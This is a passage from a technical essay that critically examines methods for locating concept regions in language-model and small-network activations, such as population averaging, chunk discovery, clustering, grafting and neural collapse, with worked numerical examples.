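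Unit 2 is selected at every tolerance because its activity is 0.2 for every cat, but its activity is also 0.2 for both dogs. The rule for C(s) selects units whose activity is steady across occurrences of the concept, and other inputs affect the selection only through the choice of tolerance. A unit with the same activity for every input would therefore be in the support set of every concept, although it cannot help detect any of them.

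A perfect rate on the recorded occurrences doesn't guarantee a perfect rate on new ones. Suppose the centre and the support set were fixed in advance, and that n recorded occurrences and one new one were independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + 1 scores would be equally likely to be the largest, so the new one would exceed Δ with probability 1/(n + 1). That is one in four with three recorded occurrences and one in a hundred with 99. The real miss rate is probably higher, because the method fits the mean and the support set to the recorded occurrences, not to the new one.

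### More occurrences and a moving mean

Wu and colleagues justify the averaging by the strong law of large numbers. If the occurrences are independent draws from one distribution, their mean m converges to the true mean as the sample grows. The law does not apply to C(s) and Δ(s), because they depend on the most extreme occurrences, and a larger sample usually contains more extreme ones.

If the mean and tolerance are fixed, additional occurrences can only shrink the support set, because each one is another test that every unit must pass. Suppose a unit's activity at "cat" is normally distributed and the tolerance is three standard deviations. The unit then has a 99.73 percent chance of passing one test, about a 76 percent chance of passing 100 independent tests, and only about a 7 percent chance of passing 1,000. A researcher with a larger corpus may therefore find fewer units for "cat"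 in the same network.

In the actual method, the mean changes as occurrences are added, so a unit that failed can pass later. Suppose a unit has the values 0, 0 and 0.8 at three occurrences. Its mean is about 0.27, and the value 0.8 is about 0.53 away, so the unit fails at a tolerance of 0.5. If a fourth occurrence also gives 0.8, the mean rises to 0.4, every value is 0.4 away from it, and the unit passes.

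The difference between the unit's highest and lowest values, R, limits such returns. Wherever the mean lies, at least one of these two values is R/2 or more away from it. Once R exceeds twice the tolerance, the unit fails permanently, because further occurrences can't reduce R. If R is no greater than the tolerance, the unit always passes, so a change in the mean can affect the result only when R is between one and two times the tolerance.

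If the tolerance is strict enough, or there are enough occurrences, all units may fail. The score is then an empty sum, which is 0 for every vector, and Δ is also 0, so the detector accepts every vector and its region is the whole space. Its true and false positive rates are both 1, so the search chooses another tolerance if one does better. With only one occurrence, the mean is the recorded vector itself, so every unit passes, Δ is 0, and the region is that single point.

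Wu and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may make a word harder to identify if the network has different states for it in different contexts. For example, if one unit is near 1 at half the occurrences and near 5 at the other half, its mean is about 3. A strict tolerance removes the unit, while a loose one keeps it and puts the centre of the ball between the two groups of values.

### The choice of axes

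Because the method tests units one at a time, the region it finds depends on the axes of the space. If a layer has two units and the cat vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the mean is (2, 2), and each unit deviates from it by up to 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, the support set is empty, so the region is the whole plane.

Turning the axes by 45 degrees puts one along the diagonal and the other perpendicular to it. The points do not move, but their coordinates become about (1.41, 0), (2.83, 0) and (4.24, 0). The second coordinate never varies, so it passes at the same tolerance, and Δ is 0. The region changes from the whole plane to the diagonal line.

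We can make such a change without altering what the network computes. If the next step multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of weights, we can rotate the vector and rotate the weights to compensate, without changing the product. This works for the hidden states of LLaMA-3, the Meta language model in which Wu and colleagues looked for "cheese". Its layers first normalise a vector by its length, which a rotation does not affect, and then scale each unit by a constant that we can fold into the next matrix. After the rotation, the model would give the same output for every text, but population averaging could find different regions in it.

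Rescaling causes a similar problem. If we multiply one unit's activity by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its effect on the next layer is unchanged, but its activity now deviates ten times as much from its mean and may fail the test. There are better grounds for treating units one by one in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, because individual units have a real role in the computation there. In other layers, the support set partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

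Discrete sequence chunking depends on the axes in the same way, because its boxes are parallel to them. A ball defined over all the units does not depend on them, because rotating the axes leaves distances unchanged.

### Unsupervised chunk discovery

Both problems of population averaging, the need for labels and the dependence on axes, disappear in the method that Wu and colleagues call unsupervised chunk discovery. It learns a dictionary of K vectors, D₁ to D_K, each with as many numbers as the layer has units. It compares a dictionary entry with an activation vector by the cosine of the angle between them:

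SIM(D_k, x) = (D_k · x) / (‖D_k‖ ‖x‖).

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For M recorded vectors x₁ to x_M, the method minimises the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ max_k SIM(D_k, x_m), summed over all m from 1 to M.

Wu and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2,000 entries for each layer of LLaMA-3, using the 4,096-unit vectors the model produced while processing Jane Austen's *Emma*. For each vector, the loss counts only the entry closest to it in angle, so training turns each entry towards the vectors for which it is the closest.

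The region of an entry contains all the vectors that are closer in angle to it than to any other entry. Let u_k be the entry D_k rescaled to length 1. A vector x is at least as close to entry k as to entry l when u_k · x ≥ u_l · x, that is, when (u_k − u_l) · x ≥ 0. The vectors that satisfy this inequality form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The region of entry k is the overlap of these half-spaces for all other entries, so it is a convex cone with flat sides. If the region contains x, it also contains 10x and 0.001x, so the strength of a layer's activity does not affect which region its vector falls in.

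Because the cones partition the space, apart from ties and the zero vector, the method assigns every vector to a dictionary entry, even if the vector points away from all of them. For example, suppose a dictionary in the plane has two entries, (4, 1) for "cat" and (1, 4) for "dog". The vector (−3, −1) is about 122 degrees from the dog entry and 176 degrees from the cat entry, so the method classifies it as "dog". A researcher could also require a minimum cosine, which would leave some vectors unassigned.

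Moving the origin changes the cosine between two vectors, although rotation does not. For example, the angle between (4, 1) and (1, 4) is about 62 degrees. Adding 100 to every coordinate leaves the distance between the two points at about 4.2 but shrinks the angle to less than 2 degrees. If the activation vectors in a layer share a large common component, the cosines between them will all be close to 1, so subtracting that component first can affect the cones.

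This loss is the objective of spherical k-means. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to prepare its own dictionary. Spherical k-means rescales every vector to length 1, assigns it to the centre nearest in angle, and then points each centre in the direction of the sum of its vectors. For a fixed group of vectors, this direction minimizes the loss, because the sum of their cosines with a unit vector u equals u · S, where S is the sum of the rescaled vectors, and u · S is largest when u points along S.

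A drawback of the maximum in the loss is that an entry that is never the closest to any vector has no effect on the loss. Training therefore does not move that entry, and it can stay unused, so K is only an upper limit on the number of regions that contain data.

The method does not label the regions it finds. To interpret them, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly the use of each entry correlated with each part of speech over the first 5,000 words of the corpus. A researcher who wants a region for "cat" may find that none of the 2,000 cones matches it, because the loss only rewards small angles, whether or not the cones correspond to human concepts.

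### Clustering vectors into latent concepts

Researchers were already grouping activation vectors without labels before anyone called the groups chunks. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered the vectors of about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles in BERT, an early language model. Their procedure starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters until 1,000 are left. At each step it merges the pair that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their clusters. For clusters A and B, with sizes a and b and means m_A and m_B, merging adds

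(ab/(a + b)) ‖m_A − m_B‖².

If two clusters of ten vectors have means at (4, 1) and (1, 4), merging them adds 5 × 18 = 90 to the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster means. Merging a cluster of ten with a single vector at the same distance adds only about 16, so stray vectors tend to join an existing cluster before two large clusters merge.

In this approach, a concept is a group of words whose relation people can recognise. Three annotators looked at 279 of the 1,000 clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 243 (87 percent) meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and a neighbouring one contained those used for sums of money. A dictionary of word types would not separate them, since "9.6" can be either. Another cluster combined "Moms" and "Granny" with "housekeeper" and "Nanny", which Dalvi and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the training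 data. The annotators' judgements are evidence that the clusters make sense to people, but they do not show that BERT treats the members of a cluster alike.

The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) presents its notion of a concept as consistent with this one, but defines a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned to represent. Unlike a cluster, which is a list of the occurrences that went into it, a description can also apply to words that nobody has recorded.

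The merging procedure has an advantage over both cones and separate balls because it produces a tree, in which the two clusters of decimal numbers are branches of a larger group. A vector can therefore belong to both a narrow concept, such as "cat", and a broader one, such as "animal". For 142 of 187 clusters, the annotators judged that the cluster and its nearest neighbour in the tree formed a meaningful group.

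This clustering method also has two drawbacks. First, it divides only the recorded vectors, so assigning a new vector to a region requires a further rule. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) uses the same clustering and adds a trained classifier that assigns new vectors to the clusters. Second, it needs a lot of memory because it compares every vector with every other. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors, which form about 20 billion pairs, require 400 gigabytes. They reduced the number of vectors by leaving out grammatical words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, so the analysis excluded many common words.

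Later methods replace the tree with a codebook, a learned list of centres, and assign each vector to the nearest centre. Garg and colleagues use the centres as a bottleneck between two layers. An encoder slightly modifies a vector from the lower layer, the method replaces the result with a centre from the codebook, and a decoder reconstructs the vectors of the higher layer. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does the same within a single layer. In the space of the encoder's outputs, the regions are Voronoi cells with flat sides. The 2026 encoder is partly nonlinear, so the corresponding boundaries in the layer's own space can bend, and the regions need not be convex.

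The codebook can cluster large sets of vectors quickly and with little memory. Yu and colleagues compared three methods on vectors that the language model Qwen2.5 produced while processing film reviews. Their codebook handled 500,000 vectors in about nine minutes with 2.5 gigabytes of memory. K-means, which moves each centre to the mean of its nearest vectors, took about seven minutes but needed 17.5 gigabytes. Hierarchical clustering took about three and a half hours for only 100,000 vectors and failed on more than 200,000.

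Whether the codebook finds better concepts is less clear. Yu and colleagues measured how much a model's confidence changed after they removed a concept from the vector that determines its answer. On Llama 2, removing the codebook's concepts had the largest effect for all three datasets. On RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, k-means did slightly better for two of the three. Other language models also gave mixed judgements of the concepts, and they ranked the k-means concepts well ahead for news articles processed by Llama 2.

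To remove a concept, these researchers take its centre v and subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along v:

h′ = h − ((h · v)/‖v‖²) v.

This operation uses only the direction of v. It would be the same if the centre were twice as far from the origin or the region had entirely different boundaries, so its effect on the output is evidence about a direction and does not test the region around the centre. A large effect also does not mean that the operation only erased information. When Garg and colleagues removed concepts from RoBERTa's vectors for film reviews, the accuracy of a classifier that reads the reviewer's opinion from those vectors fell from about 88 percent to 6 percent. The opinion is either positive or negative, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy far below that means the classifier still has the information but gives reversed answers.

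## Do the regions found so far detect concepts, and does the network use them?

The reflection hypothesis of Wu and colleagues holds that a trained network's activity mirrors the regularities in its data. If this is right, a word like "cheese" that recurs in the text should keep producing a characteristic pattern of activity. A detector can test whether the pattern recurs. To test whether the network uses the pattern, a researcher has to change the activity and observe the output. Wu and colleagues ran both kinds of test, first on a very small network and then on large language models.

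### A network with twelve units

Wu and colleagues trained the small network, a recurrent one with 12 hidden units, to predict the next letter in three kinds of sequence. These were ABCD repeated without a break, ABCD scattered among Es, and ABCD scattered among random Es, Fs and Gs. Reading ABCD takes four steps, so each occurrence yields 4 × 12 = 48 activation values. They averaged these values over all occurrences to get a template. After training, the activity at ABCD stayed so close to the template that a threshold on the mean squared deviation was enough to pick out the word.

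Discrete sequence chunking worked equally well. With five clusters per unit, 5¹² (about 244 million) strings are possible, but a sample table for a network trained on sequences in which ABCD appears among Es lists only 16. A, B, C and D have one string each, and E has the other twelve. Using such a table, Wu and colleagues recovered the current letter from the network's state without error on test sequences.

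These results depend less on training than one might think. As Wu and colleagues write the network's equations, its state is

h(n) = A h(n − 1) + B x(n) + b,

where x(n) encodes the current letter, A and B are matrices of weights, and b is a fixed vector. Take two places in the text where the last k letters are the same. The terms for those letters cancel when we subtract one state from the other, which leaves Aᵏ times the difference between the states k steps earlier. If A at least halves the length of every vector, four shared letters reduce the old difference to a sixteenth or less. The states after two occurrences of ABCD are then nearly equal, even if the weights are random. The current letter is also easy to recover, because it enters the state directly through B x(n).

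A comparison with untrained networks is therefore more informative, and Wu and colleagues made one on sequences containing the words CDAB, AB and ABCD. Over ten runs, the trained networks had more distinct states and more recurring chunks than the untrained ones. They interpret the extra states as a way of distinguishing AB on its own from AB inside ABCD. But a network that reads from left to right can't make that distinction at the B if the preceding letters are the same, because it hasn't yet read the C. It can distinguish an AB that follows CD from one that follows E. The dictionary of chunks was also larger than the real vocabulary, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may be an artefact of using too many clusters.

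Another test used vocabularies built by repeatedly joining two existing words into a new one. Networks trained on vocabularies with more levels had more chunks, as the hypothesis predicts.

### "Cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake"

Wu and colleagues applied population averaging to the language model LLaMA-3-8B as it processed a short passage praising cheesecake, and found chunks for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake". They then tested the detectors on a second short passage praising cheesecake. They describe the true positive rates as high and the false positive rates as low, with better detection in earlier layers than in later ones.

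The test is small and partly repeats the first passage. Counting capitalised forms, the second passage contains "cheese" 12 times as a separate word, "cake" 14 times and "cheesecake" 21 times. LLaMA-3 computes the vector at a word from that word and the ones before it, and Wu and colleagues fed it each sentence from the beginning, so two sentences that open with the same words give identical vectors for those words at every layer. Both passages have a sentence that opens "Every bite of cheesecake", another that opens "The crust of cheesecake", and sentences that begin with each of the three words. As a result, 9 of the 47 test occurrences exactly repeat training occurrences. The detector accepts every training occurrence, so it must accept these nine too.

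That leaves ten new occurrences of "cheese", all in an essay on the same subject and in the same style. If the occurrences were independent, a detector that finds only 75 percent of occurrences in general would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all ten.

Wu and colleagues also tested the 100 most frequent English words, training on an essay about human connection and testing on one about life choices, two passages with less in common. The detectors tended to do better for words with a specific meaning than for prepositions, which the network may represent with different states in different contexts. They later extended the word tests to T5, a transformer with a separate encoder and decoder; RWKV, a large recurrent network; and Mamba, a state space model, which also carries a running state through the text. Testing different architectures matters for the reflection hypothesis,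 because regularities in the data should affect a network's representations whatever its architecture. Wu and colleagues have published their code, so other groups can repeat the tests on passages with less overlap.

### A word or a concept?

A detector for the concept of cheese should respond to "cheddar", to the French "fromage" and perhaps to an "it" that refers to a piece of Brie, but not to "cheese" when a photographer asks people to say it. Neither cheesecake passage includes the name of a particular cheese or uses the word "cheese" in another sense, so a detector that responds only to the word itself would pass the test.

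Such a detector needs very little of the network's computation. Wu and colleagues point out that detection is usually perfect at the embedding layer, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. Each later layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and this running total is the residual stream. The vector at a late layer is therefore e + u, where e is the word's embedding and u is the sum of what the layers have added.

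Suppose that u stays within a distance r of a mean shared by all words. Then the vectors for "cheese" lie in one ball of radius r and those for "wine" in another, and the balls are separate if the two embeddings are more than 2r apart. Random embeddings easily meet this condition. If each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding is drawn independently with mean 0 and variance 1, two embeddings are about √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90 apart, so r can be as large as 45. An untrained model could therefore have a good region for "cheese". Running the cheesecake test on a LLaMA-3 with random weights would show how much of the detection depends on training.

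John Hewitt and Percy Liang addressed a similar problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label, such as a part of speech, from activation vectors. It may succeed because the network's representation encodes the label, or because the probe memorises which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang therefore also trained each probe on a control task, in which every word type has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can solve this task only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective because they did well on both tasks.

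For "cheese", the real task and the control task are practically the same. Detecting one word is as arbitrary as detecting any other, so performance could not be better on the real task than on the control. A concept that covers several words would allow a proper comparison, with a random set of words as the control. In many dimensions, a ball may be able to detect even a random set.

If m is the mean of k random embeddings of the kind just described, with d numbers each, the expected squared distance to m is d(1 − 1/k) for the k members and d(1 + 1/k) for any other word. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, these are about 3,686 and 4,506, and individual values fluctuate by only 80 to 100. A ball of squared radius 4,000 around m therefore usually contains all ten words and almost no others. With 100 words, the gap between the expected values shrinks to 82, about the size of the fluctuations, and a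 ball no longer separates members from other words. Population averaging can therefore produce a region for a small category that means nothing. A region for ten dairy products is evidence of a concept only if it does better than regions for random sets of ten words.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They argue that a probe estimates how much information about a label the vectors contain, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however much it memorises. They also observe that a vector computed from a sentence can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. This is a good objection if we only want to know whether the information is present. But the sentence already contains the information about where the word "cheese" occurs, so finding it in a vector is no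 reason to credit the network with a concept. For that, we need to know how the network has arranged the information, and control tasks are directly relevant to this.

### Parts of speech in *Emma*

The 2,000-entry dictionary that Wu and colleagues learned from *Emma* is a better candidate for abstract concepts, because they didn't specify in advance which concepts to find. For each part-of-speech tag and layer, they recorded the highest correlation with any entry over the novel's first 5,000 words. For some tags, they report very strong correlations that peak in earlier layers and persist in later ones. They write that some entries are "purely responsible" for a tag, and give possessive nouns as the example.

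A correlation near 1 requires a single entry to be active at nearly all the words with a given tag. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 words have the tag, and that an entry is active at 100 of them and at no other words. If we record only whether the entry is active at each word, the correlation is about 0.70.

However, some tags are almost the same as single words. In the Penn Treebank scheme, which Wu and colleagues used, "to" has its own tag. The scheme has no tag for possessive nouns, and the nearest one marks the possessive ending, an apostrophe with or without an s. If this is the tag they mean, the entry may have just collected the occurrences of one token. Even a random labelling of word types, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would allow a perfect correlation here. Nouns or adjectives would be more convincing, because they include many different words.

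Taking the highest of 2,000 correlations also tends to produce a large value by chance. If all the entries were in use, each would cover only 2.5 of the 5,000 words on average, so a rare tag can match a rare entry by luck. *verified knowledge extraction from language models relations*, a forum post about a pilot study on one small model, describes how easily this kind of search misleads. Its author extracted 55 facts from the model and found all 55 correct, but then calculated that guessing "French" for every subject would pass the same test 88.9 percent of the time. Two more apparent successes, one of them with single neurons, disappeared when the author searched equally widely for the random baseline. An equivalent baseline for *Emma* would shuffle the tags between word types and again take the highest correlation across the 2,000 entries.

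It is also unclear how well the entries fit the activity. In layer 10, the cosine between a vector and its best entry was typically around 0.5, so the entry accounts for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. The best of 2,000 random entries in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.05. But if the vectors in the layer share a large common component, a dictionary with a single entry could also do far better than random entries.

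### Stories about buying food

The most abstract concept in the tests is a story schema, in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, goes somewhere to eat it and reacts. Wu and colleagues used 20 stories that follow the schema and 13 control stories for training, and another 18 schema stories and 15 controls for testing. In one training story, the narrator buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. One test story involves a latte in a coffee shop instead. In the control stories, people eat leftovers on the couch or a burrito from home. Wu and colleagues conclude in their slides that chunks encode the abstract schema.

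Recognising one word isn't enough to pass this test, because "muffin" and "latte" are different tokens. It also matters that the test stories are new, because in so large a space some boundary will separate any 33 vectors. But the control stories differ from the others in more than the schema. In the examples on the slides, both stories that follow the schema open with "I went to the", and neither control story does. A detector of outings or of purchases could separate these examples without representing the order of events. Controls with the same events in a different order would rule this out. For example, the narrator could smile, take a bite, walk to the park and only then buy the muffin. A story about buying a book and reading it in the park would test whether the region has anything to do with food.

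### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues also compared their word detectors with the units of sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to look for concepts in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector from a long list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number is called a latent, and its value is typically

z = max(0, w·h + b),

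where h is the activation vector, and w and b are learned weights. A researcher who sets a threshold on one latent gets a half-space as the region for a concept. Wu and colleagues selected the latents that were most active for the concept, and report that their chunks detected it better than the best of them.

A single latent is a weak baseline, however. Population averaging uses labelled occurrences to fit a mean on up to 4,096 units, whereas the autoencoder learned its latents without the labels and may have divided "cheese" among several of them. The most active latent may also be active for nearly every word. In work published on OpenAI's alignment blog, researchers instead select latents by their estimated effect on the output. They approximate this effect from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the latent, and compare completions that show a certain behaviour with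 completions that don't.

A linear probe fitted to the same labels would be a fairer comparison. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared such probes with autoencoders at detecting harmful requests that users had disguised with "jailbreaks". Probes on the whole activation vector were nearly perfect, even for kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data, while probes on a single latent did much worse. The chunks' better results are therefore what we would expect from any method that uses the labels and the whole population, and they are not evidence that a ball is the right shape. They also do not show which method is better for changing a model's behaviour, where *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

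### Changing the state of the small network

To test whether a network uses the regions, Wu and colleagues changed the activity directly, starting with the small recurrent network. When they replaced its state with the one typical of A and gave it the letter B, it predicted C. With the state typical of C and the letter D, it predicted E.

This had to happen if the replacement was an exact copy of an earlier state, because a recurrent network's output depends only on its current input and its state. The experiment is informative to the extent that the replacement is only a typical state, such as the centre of a cluster. The network may never have visited that point, yet it responds to it as it does to the real states nearby, as one would expect if the cluster were a region with a single meaning.

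A second experiment puts a state into a context where it has never occurred. Wu and colleagues trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then on a new word, ABCDLMN, which joins the first word to the end of the third. A network trained only on the old words predicts an E after ABCD. In one of the two networks, whenever the letter D appeared, they inserted the average state that follows J and K, which made the network predict L. This network did better on the new word than the unmodified one.

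The advantage comes partly from the experimenters, who knew where the two pieces met and supplied the right state there. But the grafted state also worked with D, an input it had never appeared with. This network can therefore reuse the state after JK in at least one new context.

### Grafting and freezing words in LLaMA-3

In LLaMA-3, grafting means setting the units of a word's support set to the chunk's mean values at one position in the prompt, then letting the model continue. In the slides' example, the prompt is "Hello, how are you doing?" Without a graft, LLaMA-3 introduced itself as a young and passionate student of law. It wrote about the sweetness of cakes after a "cake" graft and about the uses of cheese after a "cheese" graft. Wu and colleagues also measured how well grafting works, with N = 100, and describe it as effective for many concepts and kinds of prompt.

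Wu and colleagues infer that chunks causally influence the computation. This is reasonable for the mean values, because something in them is enough to turn the conversation to cake, which could not happen if the later layers ignored them. It is less clear how much the result reveals about the concept, because the mean comes from positions where the model has just read "cake". Putting it into a greeting may amount to inserting the word "cake" into the prompt, which would naturally lead the model to write about cake.

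In one control, Wu and colleagues grafted the input instead of the state, which is the right comparison for separating the word's effect from the state's. If the two interventions have the same effect, the grafted state substitutes for the word. A further test would be to graft the average vector for "cheddar", "Brie" and "Gouda" and see whether the model writes about cheese in general.

A graft also removes the information that was there before. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about activation patching, the general name for replacing part of a network's activity with activity from elsewhere. Patching usually replaces parts of the residual stream, so it overrides the information those parts held. If the support set contains most of the units, a "cake" graft deletes most of what LLaMA-3 had computed about the greeting at that position. Grafting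 the mean values of an unrelated word would show how much of the change comes from this loss.

Moreover, a graft at the mean tests only one point of the region, while the claim that a region is a concept applies to all of its points. If the ball for "cake" has radius r, one could graft vectors at distances of r/2, r and 2r from its centre, in many directions. If the model wrote about cake just as often at 2r as at r/2, it would not be using the detector's boundary.

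Wu and colleagues also froze the units of the support set at zero and gave LLaMA-3 prompts that would normally lead it to produce the word. They report that this can keep the model from producing the word. This result is harder to interpret than those of the grafts, because setting a unit to zero can push it outside its normal range. The support set tends to contain units that vary little, such as one that always stays between 4 and 5.

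Zeroing some units also changes the effect of the others, because LLaMA-3 divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it. For the vector (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the root mean square is about 1.56, so the last three entries become 0.32. If we set the first entry to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.43 and the same three entries become 1.15, more than three times as large. The model might therefore fail to write "cheese" even if the zeroed units have no specific connection to cheese. Setting the units to their average over ordinary text would disturb the model less. A good test would also check that the model still writes fluently about other subjects, and that it can still write "cheese" after fixing the values of an equally large random set of units.

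### Effects through unused pathways

Even an intervention with a specific and sensible effect can mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how this can happen with two directions in a layer. Activity along the first varies with the concept, but later computation does not depend on it. Activity along the second could change the output but hardly varies on normal inputs, so they call this direction dormant. When a researcher patches along a mixture of the two, a difference in activity along the first direction also changes the activity along the second. The output then changes as if the layer carried the concept to the output, although the network normally uses another route. The three researchers found cases of this in language models that had to recall facts or work out which person a sentence refers to.

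The same thing can happen when a researcher grafts single units. Suppose a layer has two units, whose values are close to (1, 10) for cats and (−1, −10) for dogs. The next layer uses only 10 × (first value) − (second value). This is always about 0, so it carries no information about the animal, which the next layer gets elsewhere. Across cats, the first unit varies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 9 and 11. With a tolerance of 0.5, population averaging keeps the first unit and drops the second. Grafting the "cat" value into a dog's vector gives (1, −10), so the next layer receives 10 × 1 + 10 = 20, which never occurs for a real cat or dog. If a large value happens to favour the output "cat", the graft appears to work perfectly.

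In this example, replacing both units gives (1, 10), so the next layer receives 0 again and the effect disappears. A researcher can therefore check for this problem by grafting the whole activation vector as well as the support set. If grafting only the support set has a much larger effect, it probably creates a combination of values that the network doesn't normally produce.

In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the proposed definition. They argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. If they are right, a dormant component is not enough reason to dismiss a result. Each graft still needs checking, though, because the two-unit layer makes no use of the animal until someone intervenes.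 The check would take little work for "cake" in LLaMA-3, since it needs only the vectors that Wu and colleagues already averaged.

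## Does one concept occupy one region or several?

A ball around an average describes a concept well only if the concept's occurrences produce similar activation vectors. Wu and colleagues' small recurrent networks give reason to doubt that they do. In one network, the letter E had twelve state strings (each containing one cluster number per unit), while every other letter had one. Wu and colleagues presume that the network creates the extra states to distinguish Es in different contexts.

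In the training text, ABCD alternates with runs of 1 to 20 Es, and every length is equally likely. The chance that the next letter is A rises from 1 in 20 after the first E of a run to 1 in 2 after the nineteenth, and A always follows the twentieth. A network that kept track of the number of Es could therefore predict the next letter better than one with a single state for E.

But the strings also suggest a simpler origin. The sample table seems to list them in the order in which they occurred, since the rows for A, B, C and D are consecutive. Seven strings for E follow the row for D:

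| E after D | State string | Units that differ from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 300000000020 | – |
| 2nd | 340432012022 | 7 |
| 3rd | 440332412200 | 6 |
| 4th | 400040312200 | 5 |
| 5th | 402040312202 | 2 |
| 6th | 002040312202 | 1 |
| 7th | 032010212202 | 3 |

The changes mostly get smaller, which suggests that the state is settling. While the input stays the same, the network's equation makes each change in the state equal the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix. If that matrix shrinks vectors, the states approach a limit, and this happens with random weights too. The strings may therefore be stages on a single path that the clustering cut at arbitrary points. Even so, E does not fit in a small ball, because the first and seventh strings differ in 10 of the 12 units.

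A network that predicts well must have several states for some letters. In the sequences built from CDAB, AB and ABCD, for example, the D in ABCD normally comes before an E, whereas the D in CDAB comes before an A. The network computes its prediction from the current letter and its state, so if both Ds produced the same state, it would make the same prediction after both. This fits the finding that trained networks had more distinct states than untrained ones. There may likewise be more chunks than words because one word has several chunks, unless the extra chunks are the clustering artefact that Wu and colleagues warn about.

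### One wide cloud or two clusters

A clustering method divides a continuous cloud of points as readily as one with a gap in it. Suppose there is a gap, and one unit has the values −3.2, −3, −2.8, 2.8, 3 and 3.2 at six occurrences of "cat". The average is 0, which describes neither group. An interval around 0 that includes all six cats must reach from −3.2 to 3.2. If dogs have values near 0, the interval includes them too, and they lie closer to its centre than any cat does.

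This unit separates cats from dogs perfectly, but population averaging would discard it even at the loosest tolerance, 2, because every cat is at least 2.8 from the average.

Two centres, at −3 and 3, describe the cats much better than one, reducing the mean squared distance from a cat to the nearest centre from about 9.03 to 0.03. A fall this large is evidence of a gap, but a smaller fall might not be. If the values were spread evenly between −3.2 and 3.2, with no gap, a second centre would still reduce the mean squared distance to a quarter, from about 3.41 to 0.85. This comparison would help show whether E, or a word in a language model, has several regions or one elongated region.

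In LLaMA-3, the evidence for several regions is indirect. It consists of the poorer detection of words in later layers and of prepositions, which Wu and colleagues attribute in both cases to the network's distinguishing contexts. (In the later version of the work, they report good detection across all layers.)

Both results could also come from a single cloud that gets wider. Each layer adds to the word's original embedding, so the vectors for "cheese" can spread out without forming groups. Prepositions tend to be more frequent than words with a specific meaning, and a larger sample tends to raise the detector's threshold, which produces more false positives. Wu and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by using the same number of occurrences for every word and comparing how well one centre and two centres fit the vectors.

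Their dictionary for *Emma* shows the change between layers more directly. In early layers, similar entries were active at different commas, and likewise at different adjectives, but in later layers the activity diverged. Dalvi and colleagues found separate clusters for percentages and sums of money in BERT, which is better evidence that such divisions can follow meaning.

A word can also have different regions at different points in a text. Wu and colleagues found distinct patterns in LLaMA-3 before, at and after "cheese". If the patterns for an upcoming "cheese" and an earlier one both count as representing the concept, it has at least three regions in the same layer.

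### Image classes that shrink to a point

Image classifiers offer clearer evidence about the shape of regions, because each image has a label and the network itself determines the boundaries between regions. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of three standard types on seven image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They continued training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly, and recorded the activation vectors in the last layer before the output. They found that the vectors in each class moved closer to their mean until the variation within the class became negligible, and called this neural collapse.

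The class means also approach a symmetrical arrangement. After the overall mean is subtracted, they have nearly equal lengths, and the angle between any two is nearly the same and as wide as possible. If C vectors have length 1 and the angle between any two has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(C − 1). Papyan and colleagues observed cosines that converged to this limit. At this limit, the angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten, and barely more than 90 degrees for 1,000.

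In this state, the network's classifier becomes a nearest-centre rule. The weights for each class point in the direction of its mean. Because the means have equal lengths, the mean nearest to a vector h is also the one with the largest product μ·h, which is what the output layer compares. Each class therefore has one convex region, and its training images all lie close to a single point inside it.

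Whether "cat" is one region in the last layer depends on the labels. If tabbies and Siamese share the label "cat", their vectors approach the same point. If they have separate labels, their vectors approach different points, and a tabby ends up as far from a Siamese as from a lorry. Neural collapse is therefore strong evidence about the classes chosen for training, but it does not show whether a network would have grouped all cats together without a shared label.

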